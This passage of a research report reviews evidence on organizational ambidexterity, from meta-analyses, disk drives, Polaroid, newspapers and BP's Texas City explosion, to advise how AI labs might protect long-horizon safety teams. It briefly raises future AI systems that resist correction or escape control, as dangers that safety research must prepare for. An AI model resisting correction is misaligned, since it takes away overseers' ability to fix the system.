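Meta-analyses have since pooled many such studies into overall estimates. In *Organizational Ambidexterity and Performance* (2013), Junni and colleagues tried to explain why the results were so mixed. They found an overall correlation between ambidexterity and performance of only 0.06, according to Kerry and DeSimone's *Learning Organizational Ambidexterity* (2019). At that level, ambidexterity accounts for less than half of 1% of the differences in performance between firms (0.06² = 0.0036).

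The link between pursuing both kinds of work and performance was stronger outside manufacturing and at higher levels of an organisation, such as a whole firm rather than a team. It was also stronger when managers rated their own company's performance and when researchers measured everything at one time. Both are weaknesses of method, so part of the apparent benefit probably comes from how researchers collected the data.

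Other meta-analyses reached different answers. *Exploration, Exploitation, Ambidexterity, and Firm Performance* (2014) pooled 117 studies of more than 21,000 firms and reported strong effects on performance. Kerry and DeSimone examined 50 studies and argued that the usual methods miss how exploration and exploitation reinforce each other. The overlap between the two activities explained more of a firm's performance than either did alone, and estimating each separately counted 37.6% of the explained differences twice. A simpler reading is that well-run firms and firms with optimistic executives score highly on everything.

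The largest of these analyses, *Ambidexterity and innovation*, pooled 1,034 correlations from 330 studies and questioned whether ambidexterity directly affects performance. It found that exploration and exploitation each help performance by leading to innovation, but did not find that ambidexterity does.

Together, the studies suggest that doing both improves a firm's performance slightly on average, and more in research-heavy industries. The small average effect also means that firms that neglect long-term work do not reliably do worse in the market, at least within the few years that most studies cover. If firms lose so little by neglecting their own future opportunities, a lab should not expect investors to correct it for neglecting dangers to other people.

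### Separate units and their links to the rest of the firm

In *The Ambidextrous Organization*, O'Reilly and Tushman (2004) compared ways of organising long-term work. They and their colleagues studied 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation by 15 business units in nine industries. They counted an attempt as a success if it did well commercially or if the firm put what it learned to practical use.

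| How the firm organised the attempt | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Inside existing departments | 7 | About a quarter |
| Team from several departments, outside the usual chain of command | 9 | None |
| Separate unit, outside the management hierarchy | 4 | None |
| Separate unit, tied into senior management | 15 | More than 90% |

The four unsupported units and the 15 supported ones were all separate from the main business, so the difference between the groups was their connection to senior management. At least 14 of the 15 supported units succeeded, while all four unsupported units failed. If support had made no difference, the chance of all four unsupported units being among the failures would have been only about 1 in 775.

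Eight projects began under another design and later became supported separate units, and seven of them improved substantially. Three made the opposite change, and two of those got much worse. These cases are useful evidence because each project can be compared with itself before and after the change, though a project in trouble will often improve after any change of management.

O'Reilly and Tushman's explanation is that separation protects a new unit's staff and habits from the main business, while a link through senior management gives it access to cash, skilled people and customers. USA Today's online unit, for example, ran short of money and lost talented staff until the paper's publisher brought together the leaders of the print, online and television operations. Established businesses also did better when new units were set up this way, because their managers could concentrate on existing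 customers.

The advantage disappeared when the new product was meant to directly replace an existing one. In those cases, projects inside the ordinary departments did just as well.

These success rates come from a small sample, and O'Reilly and Tushman, who had advocated this design since 1996, decided which attempts counted as successes. Executives may also have given the most support to the projects that already looked most promising, in which case the support doesn't fully explain the success. The figures are better evidence that isolation is dangerous than that any firm copying the design would have a 90% chance of success.

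Jansen, Tempelaar and colleagues (2009), in *Structural Differentiation and Ambidexterity*, tested a similar idea on a larger and more ordinary group of companies. In 2005 they wrote to 4,000 private firms with at least 25 employees, and 452 executive directors answered questions about how their firm was organised. A year later, 230 of them rated their firm's innovation. Directors scored each statement about their firm from one to seven, and one of the statements on separation was that some units concentrated on the short term and others on the long term.

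A firm one standard deviation above average on the separation of its units scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on ambidexterity, the pursuit of short-term and long-term work at once. When the researchers controlled for how well the units worked together, the figure fell to 0.11, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. About half of the apparent benefit of separation therefore came through the links between units.

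Formal links between departments, such as joint teams, job rotation and shared projects, accounted for the largest part of the association between separation and ambidexterity. More separated firms had more of these links (0.32), and firms with more links were more ambidextrous (0.15), for an indirect effect of about 0.05. The indirect effect through a senior team whose members got along and supported each other was about 0.03 (0.20 × 0.15). The executive directors answered the questions about separation and links in the same survey, so the figures are consistent with firms dividing their work and then reconnecting it, but cannot show that events happened in that order.

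Bonuses based on the performance of the whole company had no detectable effect once the calculation included the other links. This conflicts with the advice of O'Reilly and Tushman, whose two model companies both introduced such bonuses. Jansen and colleagues suggest that these bonuses may not lead executives to settle their disagreements over resources. The finding matters for labs whose staff own shares, because people who all gain from the company's success can still disagree about how much compute a safety team should get in a busy month.

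Jansen's team measured ambidexterity by adding a firm's exploration score to its exploitation score. They had compared several formulas and chose this one because it predicted performance best. A high total does not show that a firm balances the two, however, because a firm that scored six and four counted as just as ambidextrous as one that scored five on both.

More recent work supports the general result. Fourné, Rosenbusch and colleagues (2019), in *Structural and contextual approaches to ambidexterity*, pooled 114 studies covering 33,492 organisations and found that structural separation helps firms of all sizes balance exploration and exploitation. They measured the balance itself, so the finding does not show whether these firms also made more money.

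### Leaving the balance to individuals

Gibson and Birkinshaw (2004) studied contextual ambidexterity in *The Antecedents, Consequences, and Mediating Role of Organizational Ambidexterity*. They surveyed 4,195 people in 41 business units about whether their unit worked coherently towards its goals and whether it adapted quickly when its markets changed. They multiplied the two scores to measure each unit's ambidexterity, so a unit had to do reasonably well on both to score highly.

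Managers rated higher-scoring units as better performers. Scores were highest where people described their workplace as demanding and disciplined but also supportive and trusting. Gibson and Birkinshaw concluded that such a workplace improves performance by helping people divide their own time better.

Asking thousands of employees at different levels gives a fuller picture than asking one director per firm, but the performance figures were still managers' opinions, and 41 units is a small sample. Their result doesn't contradict the evidence for separation, because a company can put its long-term work in a separate unit while its employees still talk to each other. Jansen and colleagues found that ease of contact between employees had the strongest direct link with ambidexterity of any factor they tested (0.17), whether or not the firm separated its units.

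Contextual ambidexterity, in which employees divide their own time between short-term and long-term work, looks less promising for long-horizon safety than for ordinary business. Businesses adapt quickly to markets by responding to signals from customers and competitors. Researchers who study loss of control get few such signals, and employees will tend to spend their time where someone notices the results, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

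### What chief executives write about

Ocasio's theory is hard to test without a way to measure what leaders attend to. *Cognition and Renewal* (Eggers and Kaplan, 2009) studied established communications technology companies during the arrival of fibre optics, which carries signals as light through thin strands of glass. It used chief executives' annual letters to shareholders to measure how much attention each one paid to fibre optics, to existing technologies and to the telecommunications industry that fibre optics would change.

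Companies entered the fibre-optics market sooner when their chief executives had written more in their letters about the technology or the industry it affected, and later when the letters focused on existing technologies. The effects of this attention depended on the company's existing skills and its orientation towards the affected industry.

This is some of the best evidence that leaders' attention matters, because the letters were written at the time of the decisions and executives could not change them later to fit the outcome. But the letters are also advertising. A chief executive might praise a new technology to impress investors, or mention it because the firm was already preparing to enter the market. Entering a market early also does not mean succeeding in it.

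This method works less well for AI labs, because a lab's leader can write at length about loss of control without promising anything that a reader could hold the company to. Fibre optics, by contrast, offered future sales, so a letter that praised it committed the company to something investors would later check. The finding that applies most easily to AI labs is that attention to existing products delayed entry into the new market.

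### The pressure of quarterly results

Analysts' quarterly profit forecasts are a more direct obstacle for many leaders of listed companies. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives. To meet an earnings target, 80% would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% would delay a new project even if that slightly reduced the company's value. To smooth earnings, 78% would give up some value, though most would give up only a little.

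The executives said what they would do, which can differ from what they actually do. The true figures could be higher, since few people are proud of damaging their own company to please analysts. The value they said they would sacrifice also belonged to their shareholders.

Accountants count most research, including safety research, as a cost in the year the company pays for it, so cutting it raises that quarter's profit. Cutting maintenance does the same, and Repenning and Sterman found that the resulting harm can stay hidden for months or years. A chief executive who cuts an alignment team's budget in March will report a higher first-quarter profit, and customers will notice no difference in the product.

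### Why the figures may mislead

Surveys of ambidexterity usually ask one senior person to describe the company and judge how well it is doing. Someone in a good mood, or proud of the firm, may give high marks on everything, which creates a link between ambidexterity and success that exists only in the answers. To reduce this risk, Jansen and colleagues sensibly left a year between their two surveys and questioned a second manager at some of the firms, whose answers agreed closely with the first manager's. They could do little about any bias from the 3,548 companies that did not reply to the first survey.

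Failed companies do not answer surveys. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 firms pursue short-term and long-term work at once, and 40 go bankrupt while the other 60 double in value. Another 100 firms stick to their current business, and all of them survive and grow by 30%. A researcher who looks only at survivors will find that the firms that did both grew by 100% and the others by 30%. Counting the bankruptcies, the first group grew by only 20%, so sticking to the current business was the better choice.

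Uotila and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing their companies from the 1989 index and following them forwards, but being in that index was already a sign of success. They used 2,754 yearly records, about two thirds of the number possible for 279 companies over 15 years. Firms that disappeared presumably account for some of the missing records.

Another difficulty is that companies choose their own structure. A firm with rich owners, patient leaders and good prospects can fund a separate unit, and would probably have done well without one. Researchers can adjust for size, age and industry, as Jansen's team did, but patience and good judgment are hard to measure in a survey. Meta-analyses don't remove this bias, because averaging 300 studies that share it gives a precise figure that is still biased.

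The studies also define success as sales growth, market value or managers' satisfaction. These measures suit research on whether a firm served its owners well, but a company that grew quickly by ignoring a danger to the public would count as a success until the harm affected its accounts. Tobin's Q reflects expectations about the future more than sales do, but investors have little reason to factor in losses that fall on others.

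### Studies closer to an experiment

Researchers can't assign company structures at random, so economists have looked for situations that chance partly decides. Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, studied shareholder votes on proposals to tie executives' pay to long-term results. When a vote is close, the outcome is almost a matter of luck, so firms where the proposal narrowly passed should otherwise be similar to firms where it narrowly failed. Firms where it narrowly passed later became more valuable and more profitable, and they invested more in innovation and in their relationships with stakeholders, who usually include employees and local communities.

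This is much stronger evidence than the surveys that long-term incentives benefit firms. It is also one of the few results in which a longer outlook seems to have benefited some people other than shareholders. However, employees and neighbours can complain or leave, so a firm that plans ahead has commercial reasons to keep them content. People who might suffer from a future AI system cannot put similar pressure on a lab.

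Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, examined what companies did under the pressure that Graham's executives described. Companies that just met analysts' profit forecasts had slower growth in research spending than companies that just missed them, and they later innovated less. Managers who just missed the forecast were paid less. The two groups of companies should otherwise differ little, so the most natural explanation is that some met the forecast by holding back on research.

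*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compares companies that completed their first public share offering with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. Simply comparing listed and private firms would mislead, because firms choose when to list. Bernstein also used movements in the Nasdaq index in the weeks after filing, because a falling market leads some firms to withdraw for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research.

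After the companies went public, the quality of their own inventions declined, skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. The companies also hired new people and bought more technology from outside. They still pursued new ideas, but in a different way.

The result is directly relevant to Anthropic's share offering, but the inventors in Bernstein's study mostly worked on things their companies hoped to sell. A listed company can also replace lost inventions by buying a smaller firm, while a lab that loses its best alignment researchers may find no suitable firm to buy.

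The newer study designs therefore confirm the older evidence on short-term pressure and add good evidence that long-term incentives can work. Comparable evidence on organizational structure is scarce, and the case for separate units still rests mainly on surveys and on O'Reilly and Tushman's study of 35 projects, although the general finding has held up across many samples.

### What a lab should expect

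If labs behave like the companies in these studies, a separate long-horizon safety team will struggle unless a senior executive is committed to defending it. Even with its own goals and office, the team could be denied the compute it needs. None of the unsupported units in O'Reilly and Tushman's sample succeeded, though they had plenty of independence.

Support from senior leaders also has to go beyond formal reporting lines. Jansen and colleagues found a link between ambidexterity and a senior team whose members trusted and defended each other. If a lab's leaders fall out over strategy, its long-term work could therefore suffer even if its departments stay the same. The harm should be greatest for a team that depends on one executive.

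The safety researchers also need regular working contact with the people who build and release models. Without it, they could do excellent work that never reaches a model. In Jansen's survey, the kind of link that includes joint projects and staff moves between teams accounted for the largest share of the benefit of separating short-term from long-term work, though that share was only about a fifth.

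Some safety work may not need a separate team. O'Reilly and Tushman found that ordinary departments did as well as separate units when the new product was a direct replacement for the old one. By analogy, the engineers who train the next model might do well at developing better ways to make it follow instructions, because they will use those methods at once. Research on controlling systems that do not exist yet has no immediate use and needs more protection.

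The comparison does not hold for executives' reasons for supporting a separate unit. At USA Today, the online business was expected to bring in revenue, so the publisher had a commercial reason to defend it against colleagues who saw it as a rival. An executive who defends long-horizon safety may be defending work that will never bring in money and will sometimes delay products that do.

Close ties with the product side carry a risk for AI safety teams that they did not carry for the newspaper, because they give product managers influence over the research as well as giving researchers influence over products. In an ordinary firm, a new unit mainly needs access to the old unit's resources, but a safety team may also need to stop the product side from doing something profitable. Jansen's team asked executives about job rotation, shared projects and temporary workgroups, but had no reason to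 ask whether one unit could block another's launch.

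## Case histories of established firms that saw a threat and failed to respond

Case histories follow a company's decisions in order, so they can show how managers who saw a threat coming did too little about it. Surveys can link a company's structure to its results, but they reveal little about this process. Some of the most detailed case histories concern disk drives, instant photography and newspapers. In all three industries, established firms knew about the new technology early and had the money or skills to pursue it.

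### Disk drives: following the best customers

Hard disk drives store a computer's data on spinning discs. From the 1970s to the 1990s, manufacturers moved from discs 14 inches across to 8, then 5.25 and 3.5. Each smaller drive held less data at first, so the companies that bought the larger drives had little use for it. The first buyers were firms building new, smaller kinds of computer.

Christensen and Bower (1996), in *Customer Power, Strategic Investment, and the Failure of Leading Firms*, found that established disk drive makers led the industry in new technology, however difficult, as long as their existing customers wanted it. The same companies failed at smaller drives, which were technically simpler. Christensen and Bower traced this to how large companies choose projects. Engineers propose more projects than the company can fund, and middle managers decide which to recommend, knowing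 their careers will suffer if they back a product nobody buys. The managers ask the sales staff, who ask their existing customers, and those customers want a higher-capacity version of the current drive. The small drive then keeps losing engineers and money to projects with definite buyers, even if senior managers never decide to stop it.

In 1980 Seagate, then a new company, launched 5.25-inch disk drives that held 5 and 10 megabytes. Makers of minicomputers, which were mid-sized office machines, were asking their suppliers for 40 and 60 megabytes, according to extracts from Christensen's 1997 book *The Innovator's Dilemma* collected by Book Excerptise. Of the four leading makers of 8-inch drives, only Micropolis became a significant manufacturer of 5.25-inch drives.

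An invented example shows why asking customers gave such poor warning. Suppose a minicomputer maker needs 40 megabytes and its needs grow by 22% a year, while the small drive starts at 10 megabytes and improves by 50% a year. The small drive will meet the maker's needs in just under seven years, but the shortfall grows for the first three, from 30 megabytes to about 39. A manager who asked customers every year during that period would hear that the small drive was falling further behind, and would be most confident in ignoring it when nearly half the time before it met their needs had gone.

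The disk drive industry's failure rate is weaker evidence for Christensen and Bower's explanation than it seems, because most new firms failed too. Seventeen firms made disk drives in 1976, and by 1995 all except IBM had failed or been acquired. Another 129 firms entered the industry in those years, and 109 of them failed. If the older firms had survived at the newcomers' rate, two or three would have been left instead of one. The histories of particular projects are better evidence for the explanation than the number of failed firms.

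### Polaroid: research without a product

Polaroid shows that a company can spend heavily on the right technology and still not use it. For decades it dominated instant photography, selling cameras cheaply and making its money on film. It was also unusually patient. Davies's MIT lecture slides, *Polaroid*, report that its SX-70 camera, launched in 1972, took eight and a half years and $500 million to develop.

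Polaroid set up a digital imaging group in 1981, and by 1989 the company was spending more than 40% of its research and development budget on digital imaging. The group first tried to make a digital camera that would print its own pictures, but the technology was not ready. By 1993 it had a working prototype of a consumer megapixel camera, arguably the first in the world. In *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, published by the Tuck School of Business, Giovanni Gavetti, who studied the company, says the digital group thought such cameras were the future of photography. Senior managers objected that a digital camera would sell no film, and their view prevailed.

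Polaroid's first digital camera, the PDC-2000, went on sale in 1996 for roughly $3,000 to $5,000. By then about 40 other companies were in the market, according to *Polaroid's Inertia on Capabilities and Belief System*, a blog post by Enterprise Garage. Polaroid had put much more money into Helios, a medical imaging system that suited its existing way of making a profit, and Helios flopped. In 1997 more than 90% of Polaroid's revenue still came from its established products, and digital imaging had lost $120 million to $130 million. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

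Tripsas and Gavetti (2000), in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, attributed this history to the beliefs of Polaroid's senior managers. The managers readily accepted that new technology mattered, because it had made Polaroid rich, so they funded the research. They also believed that a photography business makes its money on film, and they chose which products to sell accordingly. As a result, the company's product decisions worked against its research spending for years. Tripsas and Gavetti published their study before Polaroid went bankrupt, so they could not have shaped their explanation to fit that outcome, although the company was already in trouble.

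Senior managers may have been right that digital cameras would earn much less than film. Fujifilm, which also made film, survived by using its knowledge of chemicals to move into coatings, cosmetics and document processing. By 2014 its remaining cameras barely covered their operating costs.

Kodak spent decades on expensive attempts to find a new business, in photocopiers, pharmaceuticals and digital products, according to *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025). It offered $5.1 billion for the drug company Sterling in 1988, but still went bankrupt in 2012. An earlier paper, *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova, 2023), notes that writers on the subject have tended to blame Kodak's failure on inertia. That explanation, which is similar to the usual one for Polaroid, is partly wrong, because a company can also act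 early and choose badly. One anecdote that suggests inertia comes from Steven Sasson, the Kodak engineer who built the first digital camera in 1975. He recalled his managers telling him "that's cute — but don't tell anyone about it", according to Anu Wadhwa of Imperial College London.

Polaroid's example is a warning against judging an AI lab by its research budget. A lab could spend 40% of its research money on long-horizon safety and still refuse to act on any finding that would delay a product. This could happen even with sincere leaders, if they held a firm belief about how the company succeeds, such as that it must always have one of the most capable models on the market, and followed it whenever research conflicted with a launch.

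### Newspapers: how fear releases money and narrows its use

Newspapers had years of warning about the internet, and many spent a lot of money on it. Clark Gilbert's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005) helps explain why this spending often achieved little. Gilbert distinguished resource rigidity, a failure to change what a company invests in, from routine rigidity, a failure to change how it uses the investment. He found that seeing the internet as a threat helped newspapers overcome resource rigidity but made routine rigidity worse.

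A newspaper publisher who fears losing advertisers will fund a website. But the same fear leads senior managers to make decisions themselves, allow fewer experiments and rely on what the newspaper already does well, so the website will probably copy the printed paper. Managers who see the internet as an opportunity might try something new, but they will struggle to get a budget because companies rarely respond to an opportunity until they also see a threat.

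Newspapers that put their online work in a separate unit largely escaped this problem. Executives at the parent company could keep fearing the internet, and so keep funding the online work, while the people in the new unit treated it as a business to build. Gilbert (2006), in *Change in the presence of residual fit*, followed one newspaper organisation over time and concluded that the same firm can hold both views at once.

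The strongest version of Gilbert's claim, that seeing a threat is both necessary and sufficient for a firm to commit money, is a lot to conclude from a few newspapers facing the same change. ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, a business school digest, describes a later study that, because of such limitations, set out to repeat Gilbert's work and extend it to other settings.

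If the pattern holds in AI, leaders who fear losing control of future systems will fund safety research but tend to keep it close to methods the lab already uses. They might, for example, scale up the human feedback that works on today's chatbots when the problem calls for something different. A separate team with its own leader could try more unusual ideas.

### The independent unit and what it costs

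Christensen's remedy was to give the new technology to an independent organisation whose customers wanted the new product and which was small enough for small orders to matter. This can be a separate unit or a spin-out, a new company in which the parent usually keeps a share. The organisation's managers do not have to compete with projects for the parent's best customers whenever they need an engineer.

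*The Innovator's Dilemma* gives the example of Quantum, a leading maker of 8-inch disk drives. In 1984 some of its employees wanted to build a thin 3.5-inch drive that would plug into a personal computer. Quantum financed them as a separate company, Plus Development, and kept 80% of the shares. When sales of Quantum's own drives collapsed a few years later, it bought the remaining 20% and put Plus's managers in charge of the whole business. Quantum's own organisation had missed an earlier change in the market, and the company survived this one largely because it had let a small group work in a separate company.

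A company may not need a separate unit for every new technology. Danneels (2004), in *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered*, discusses Christensen's point that the same technology can disrupt one firm and suit another. The internet suited catalogue retailers, which already sent goods to people's homes, but not department stores. A catalogue retailer therefore did not need to put its website in a separate company.

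The most obvious drawback of independence is isolation, as with the unsupported units that failed in O'Reilly and Tushman's sample. Polaroid's digital engineers, by contrast, had money and laboratories but lacked the authority to decide what the company would sell. According to Enterprise Garage, Polaroid hired about 300 digital imaging engineers in the 1990s, and nearly all of them left within five years.

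A separate unit also gives up resources it would have inside the parent, such as a known brand, a sales force and experienced colleagues. The parent loses some of its most adventurous people. The unit is easy to get rid of, because the rest of the company can run without it. Polaroid, for example, opened a microelectronics laboratory in 1986 and sold it to MIT seven years later.

If the unit succeeds, the parent may want to reabsorb it. The American bookseller Barnes & Noble ran its website as a separate company from the late 1990s and bought out the other shareholders in 2004. Reabsorbing a unit can rescue the parent, as it did at Quantum, where the unit's managers took over. If the parent's managers stay in charge, the unit is more likely to lose the habits that made it useful, because its staff must again compete for money under the parent's old rules.

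A safety team would lose more from being spun out than an online bookshop would. The bookshop can buy its own computers and find its own customers, but a safety team outside the lab would lose access to unreleased models and large amounts of compute, and it would have no say over launches. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, is the closest example of a spin-out among the leading labs, but it became OpenAI's competitor, and OpenAI has no power to absorb it. Safety research has to reach the people building a lab's models, so a separate safety unit would have to come back in some form, while a successful online business could have stayed independent permanently.

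### Alternating between structures

*Sailing into the Wind* (Boumgarden, Nickerson and Zenger, 2012) examines Hewlett-Packard and USA Today and argues that firms can also do well by switching between a structure that favours exploration and one that favours exploitation. Hewlett-Packard switched several times between giving its divisions independence, which encouraged new products, and centralising control, which reduced duplication.

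Alternating between centralised and independent structures depends on habits outlasting each reorganisation. Soon after a company centralises, its engineers still have the contacts and half-finished ideas of the independent years, so for a while it gets some of the benefits of both structures. When those benefits fade, managers switch back. This plausibly explains why large companies reorganise so often, and some of the apparent indecision may be useful. However, the evidence comes from only two companies, and a researcher who already knows how things turned out can easily find a good reason for each switch.

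An AI lab might alternate by holding back new products for several months while most of its staff worked on security and alignment. The benefit could last, since engineers would keep some of what they had learned. But this approach assumes that neglected work can wait. Hewlett-Packard could make up for a missed product in its next independent period, whereas a dangerous model might arrive during a lab's commercial period. Managers also need to notice when the benefits of the last switch have faded, which is easy to see in sales figures but very hard to see in a lab's readiness for systems that do not exist yet.

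### The dispute over Christensen's theory

Christensen developed the disk drive findings into a general theory of disruptive innovation, in which simple, cheap products start in neglected markets, improve, and then displace established ones. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015) by surveying and interviewing 79 experts on 77 cases from *The Innovator's Dilemma* and a second book, which Christensen wrote with Michael Raynor. They did not mention the theory until the end, to avoid leading the experts.

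| Element of the theory | Cases where experts agreed it was present |
|---|---|
| Established firms were steadily improving their products | 53 of 77 (69%) |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 of 77 (22%) |
| Established firms were able to respond | 47 of 77 (61%) |
| Established firms floundered as a result | 48 of 77 (62%) |
| All four | 7 of 77 (9%) |

Most of the theory's poor fit comes from its requirement that products exceed what customers need, which by itself ruled out 60 cases. An expert on health care asked whether, for surgery, this would mean "too little risk of death". The requirement matters little to why firms neglect a threat they can see. The relevant cases are those where established firms were able to respond and floundered anyway. Of the 77 cases, 47 met one of these conditions and 48 met the other, so between 18 and 47 met both. Even by the critics'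 count, capable firms floundered in roughly a quarter of the cases or more, though Christensen and Raynor had chosen all 77 as examples of the theory.

King and Baatartogtokh offered less dramatic explanations for many of the failures. Some firms carried pension and health care costs that no manager could have escaped. In at least 30% of the cases, new entrants greatly outnumbered the established firms, so one of them was likely to find the best business even if all the firms were equally capable. If five old firms and 95 new ones each have the same chance of winning, a new firm wins 95% of the time, which can make the old firms look badly managed.

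The disk drive industry fits Christensen and Bower's theory only in part. One expert on the industry agreed that Seagate had overlooked the 3.5-inch drive and lost its lead for a time, but said that Seagate and other companies usually responded well to such threats. Christensen and Bower also used the theory to warn that companies were ignoring 1.8-inch drives, just as earlier companies had ignored earlier formats. Gary Marks, a vice president at the drive maker Conner Peripherals, publicly disagreed, and they told him he was making the mistake they described. But Marks was right, as larger drives remained dominant and manufacturers stopped making 1.8-inch drives.

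*Debating Disruptive Innovation*, published in the same magazine, contains separate essays by Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman. The first two defended the theory and objected to the critics' conclusions. Vázquez Sampere counted more than 40 articles that had already tested or challenged the theory, although King and Baatartogtokh had called it seldom tested. He also objected that the theory has more than four elements and that 79 experts are too few to judge 77 industries.

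The objection about experts is the strongest. Most cases depended on one expert's opinion, and e-Literate, an education technology blog, reported that 58% of the respondents were academics, who may be inclined to reject a simple account of their own subject. King and Baatartogtokh had already argued that a few mistaken experts would not change the result, but a bias shared by many of them could. The objection about missing elements does little to help the theory, because adding conditions could only reduce the number of cases that met them all, which was seven with the four conditions tested.

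Christensen had earlier defended case studies by arguing that statistical measures are too blunt to detect disruption. This argument has some merit, since a sales figure cannot show why a project lost its engineers. But it does not excuse a failed forecast, and the critics seem right to advise treating the theory as a warning.

### How far the cases can be trusted

The cases are good evidence about why firms fail to respond. At Polaroid, researchers could establish that the prototype existed before the competing products did, that the digital group wanted to sell it, and that senior managers objected because of the film business. These facts rule out ignorance as the explanation. A survey of 400 firms could not, because it would record only Polaroid's high research spending and poor results.

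Case histories are poor evidence of how often established firms fail to respond to threats, because people write them about famous failures. A company that noticed a threat, moved a few engineers and carried on attracts little interest. Christensen himself co-wrote a teaching case in which an established firm did respond. A start-up expected large companies to ignore its idea for a very thin camera, but one of them noticed, made a better camera and drove the start-up out of the market.

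A case also cannot show what would have happened if managers had chosen differently. Polaroid might have become a leading maker of digital cameras if it had launched its prototype in 1993, or it might have lost money faster. Kodak's long and costly search for a new business makes the second outcome plausible.

The same uncertainty affects any later history of a lab that closes a safety team. Documents and interviews might show that the lab's leaders knew about a danger, and that the team asked for compute that went to a product launch instead, but not whether the team's research would have worked. Proof of that would come only after a disaster, if at all.

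### When someone else pays for the neglect

Polaroid's mistakes hurt its shareholders and employees, while people who wanted digital cameras bought them from other companies. By contrast, most of the harm from neglecting long-horizon safety would fall on people outside an AI lab.

This difference affects the advice to draw from the cases. King and Baatartogtokh recommend that managers facing a new technology first calculate the value of winning, and make an orderly retreat if the market looks unprofitable. That is sensible for a film company, and it may be what Polaroid should have done. A lab that valued long-horizon safety in the same way, counting only its own gains and losses, could decide to abandon most of it. Its managers would have avoided the mistakes in these histories, because they would have seen the threat, studied it carefully and acted on their calculation, but the danger to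 everyone else would be as large as before.

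## Evidence from hazardous industries: frequent small accidents and rare disasters

Refineries, reactors and spacecraft can kill people who have no share in the profits, so the organisations that run them resemble AI labs more closely than a camera maker does. They must also do two kinds of safety work at once. Personal safety means preventing everyday injuries, such as falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases, which are rare but can kill many people inside and outside the plant. In an AI lab, product safety is closer to personal safety because the lab can learn from a steady supply of complaints, while long-horizon safety is closer to process safety.

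### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a 52-metre distillation tower after a month of maintenance. They pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without letting any out. The level gauge covered only a short span near the bottom of the tower, and shortly after one o'clock it showed 2.4 metres when the real level was 48 metres. The liquid overflowed, shot out of an outdated vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which probably caught fire when a parked pickup truck backfired. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around temporary trailers and injured 180 other people, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007).

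BP judged safety at its Texas City refinery mainly by the injury rate, the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers in a year. In July 2004 the refinery's managers told a senior BP executive that this rate was the "best ever". Meanwhile, leaks and spills had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Eight days before the explosion, the refinery's safety plan warned that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months. Two days later, the refinery's manager told supervisors that safety performance so far that year might be the best ever. Senior executives had considered intervening at the refinery but decided against it because the injury rate had improved.

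At the urging of the Chemical Safety Board, BP appointed an outside panel to examine all five of its American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker, concluded that BP had mistaken declining injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety. Injuries really had declined, but injuries and explosions have largely different causes, so a company can prevent falls very well while its alarms fail and its pipes corrode. Workers at Texas City told consultants that their managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about catastrophe.

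BP had better information than the injury rate. The refinery counted its leaks and recorded the share of process safety tasks, such as repairs recommended after an audit, that staff completed on time. That share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. The refinery's process safety manager said the decline followed a 2003 decision to drop the measure from the bonus formula. This is what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts, except that the neglected work was easy to measure and BP had stopped paying for it.

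BP's senior managers and board also got an incomplete account of problems at the refineries. The Baker Panel found that BP combined its refineries' figures as it passed them to senior managers, so the formal reports to the head of refining and marketing no longer showed how any single refinery was doing. The board received yearly reports that discussed process safety, but they made conditions in the plants look much better than they were.

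The two investigations differ on the role of cost-cutting. The Chemical Safety Board blamed the Texas City accident on cost-cutting and pressure to produce. BP set a target of cutting the refinery's budget by 25% in 1999 and asked for another 25% for 2005, though the refinery's manager got less than half of the second cut reversed. The Baker Panel did not find enough information to decide whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety. Its terms of reference did not allow it to assign blame, and it was studying five refineries rather than one accident. The Chemical Safety Board's account is more convincing about Texas City because it cites particular decisions. In 2002, for example, BP's engineers proposed connecting the vent stack to a flare, which burns escaping vapour safely, and the company chose a cheaper option.

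The consultants reported that managers found it more acceptable to save on maintenance than on personal safety, because the consequences "might occur later, on someone else's watch". The explosion cost more than $1.5 billion, and the refinery had made just over $1 billion in profit the year before. BP had a strong financial reason to prevent the disaster but failed to do so. At an AI lab, the consequences of neglecting safety may also come later, and most of the loss from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the lab.

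Halving a chatbot's rate of harmful answers is valuable, but it gives almost no information about whether a future model would resist correction. The comparison with hazardous industries is not exact, because product safety also includes preventing some rare disasters. A filter that stops a current model from helping to build a biological weapon is more like process safety, and a drop in user complaints would be just as poor a guide to whether it works.

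### Judging a risky decision by its result

The overfilling of the Texas City tower was an extreme case of a common problem. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid had risen above the range of the gauge in more than three quarters of the tower's restarts, and operators did not report these episodes. There had also been eight earlier releases from the vent stack, and BP and the refinery's previous owner, Amoco, had investigated only two of them as safety incidents.

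*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) reports experiments on why people learn so little from events like these. It defines a near-miss as an event in which chance helped to prevent a failure. In the first study, participants judged the manager of a space mission whose decisions led to success, a near-miss or failure, depending on the version. They rated the manager who had a near-miss about as highly as the one who succeeded, and rated both significantly differently from the one who failed. The participants included NASA employees and contractors as well as students, so people with experience of dangerous projects made the mistake too.

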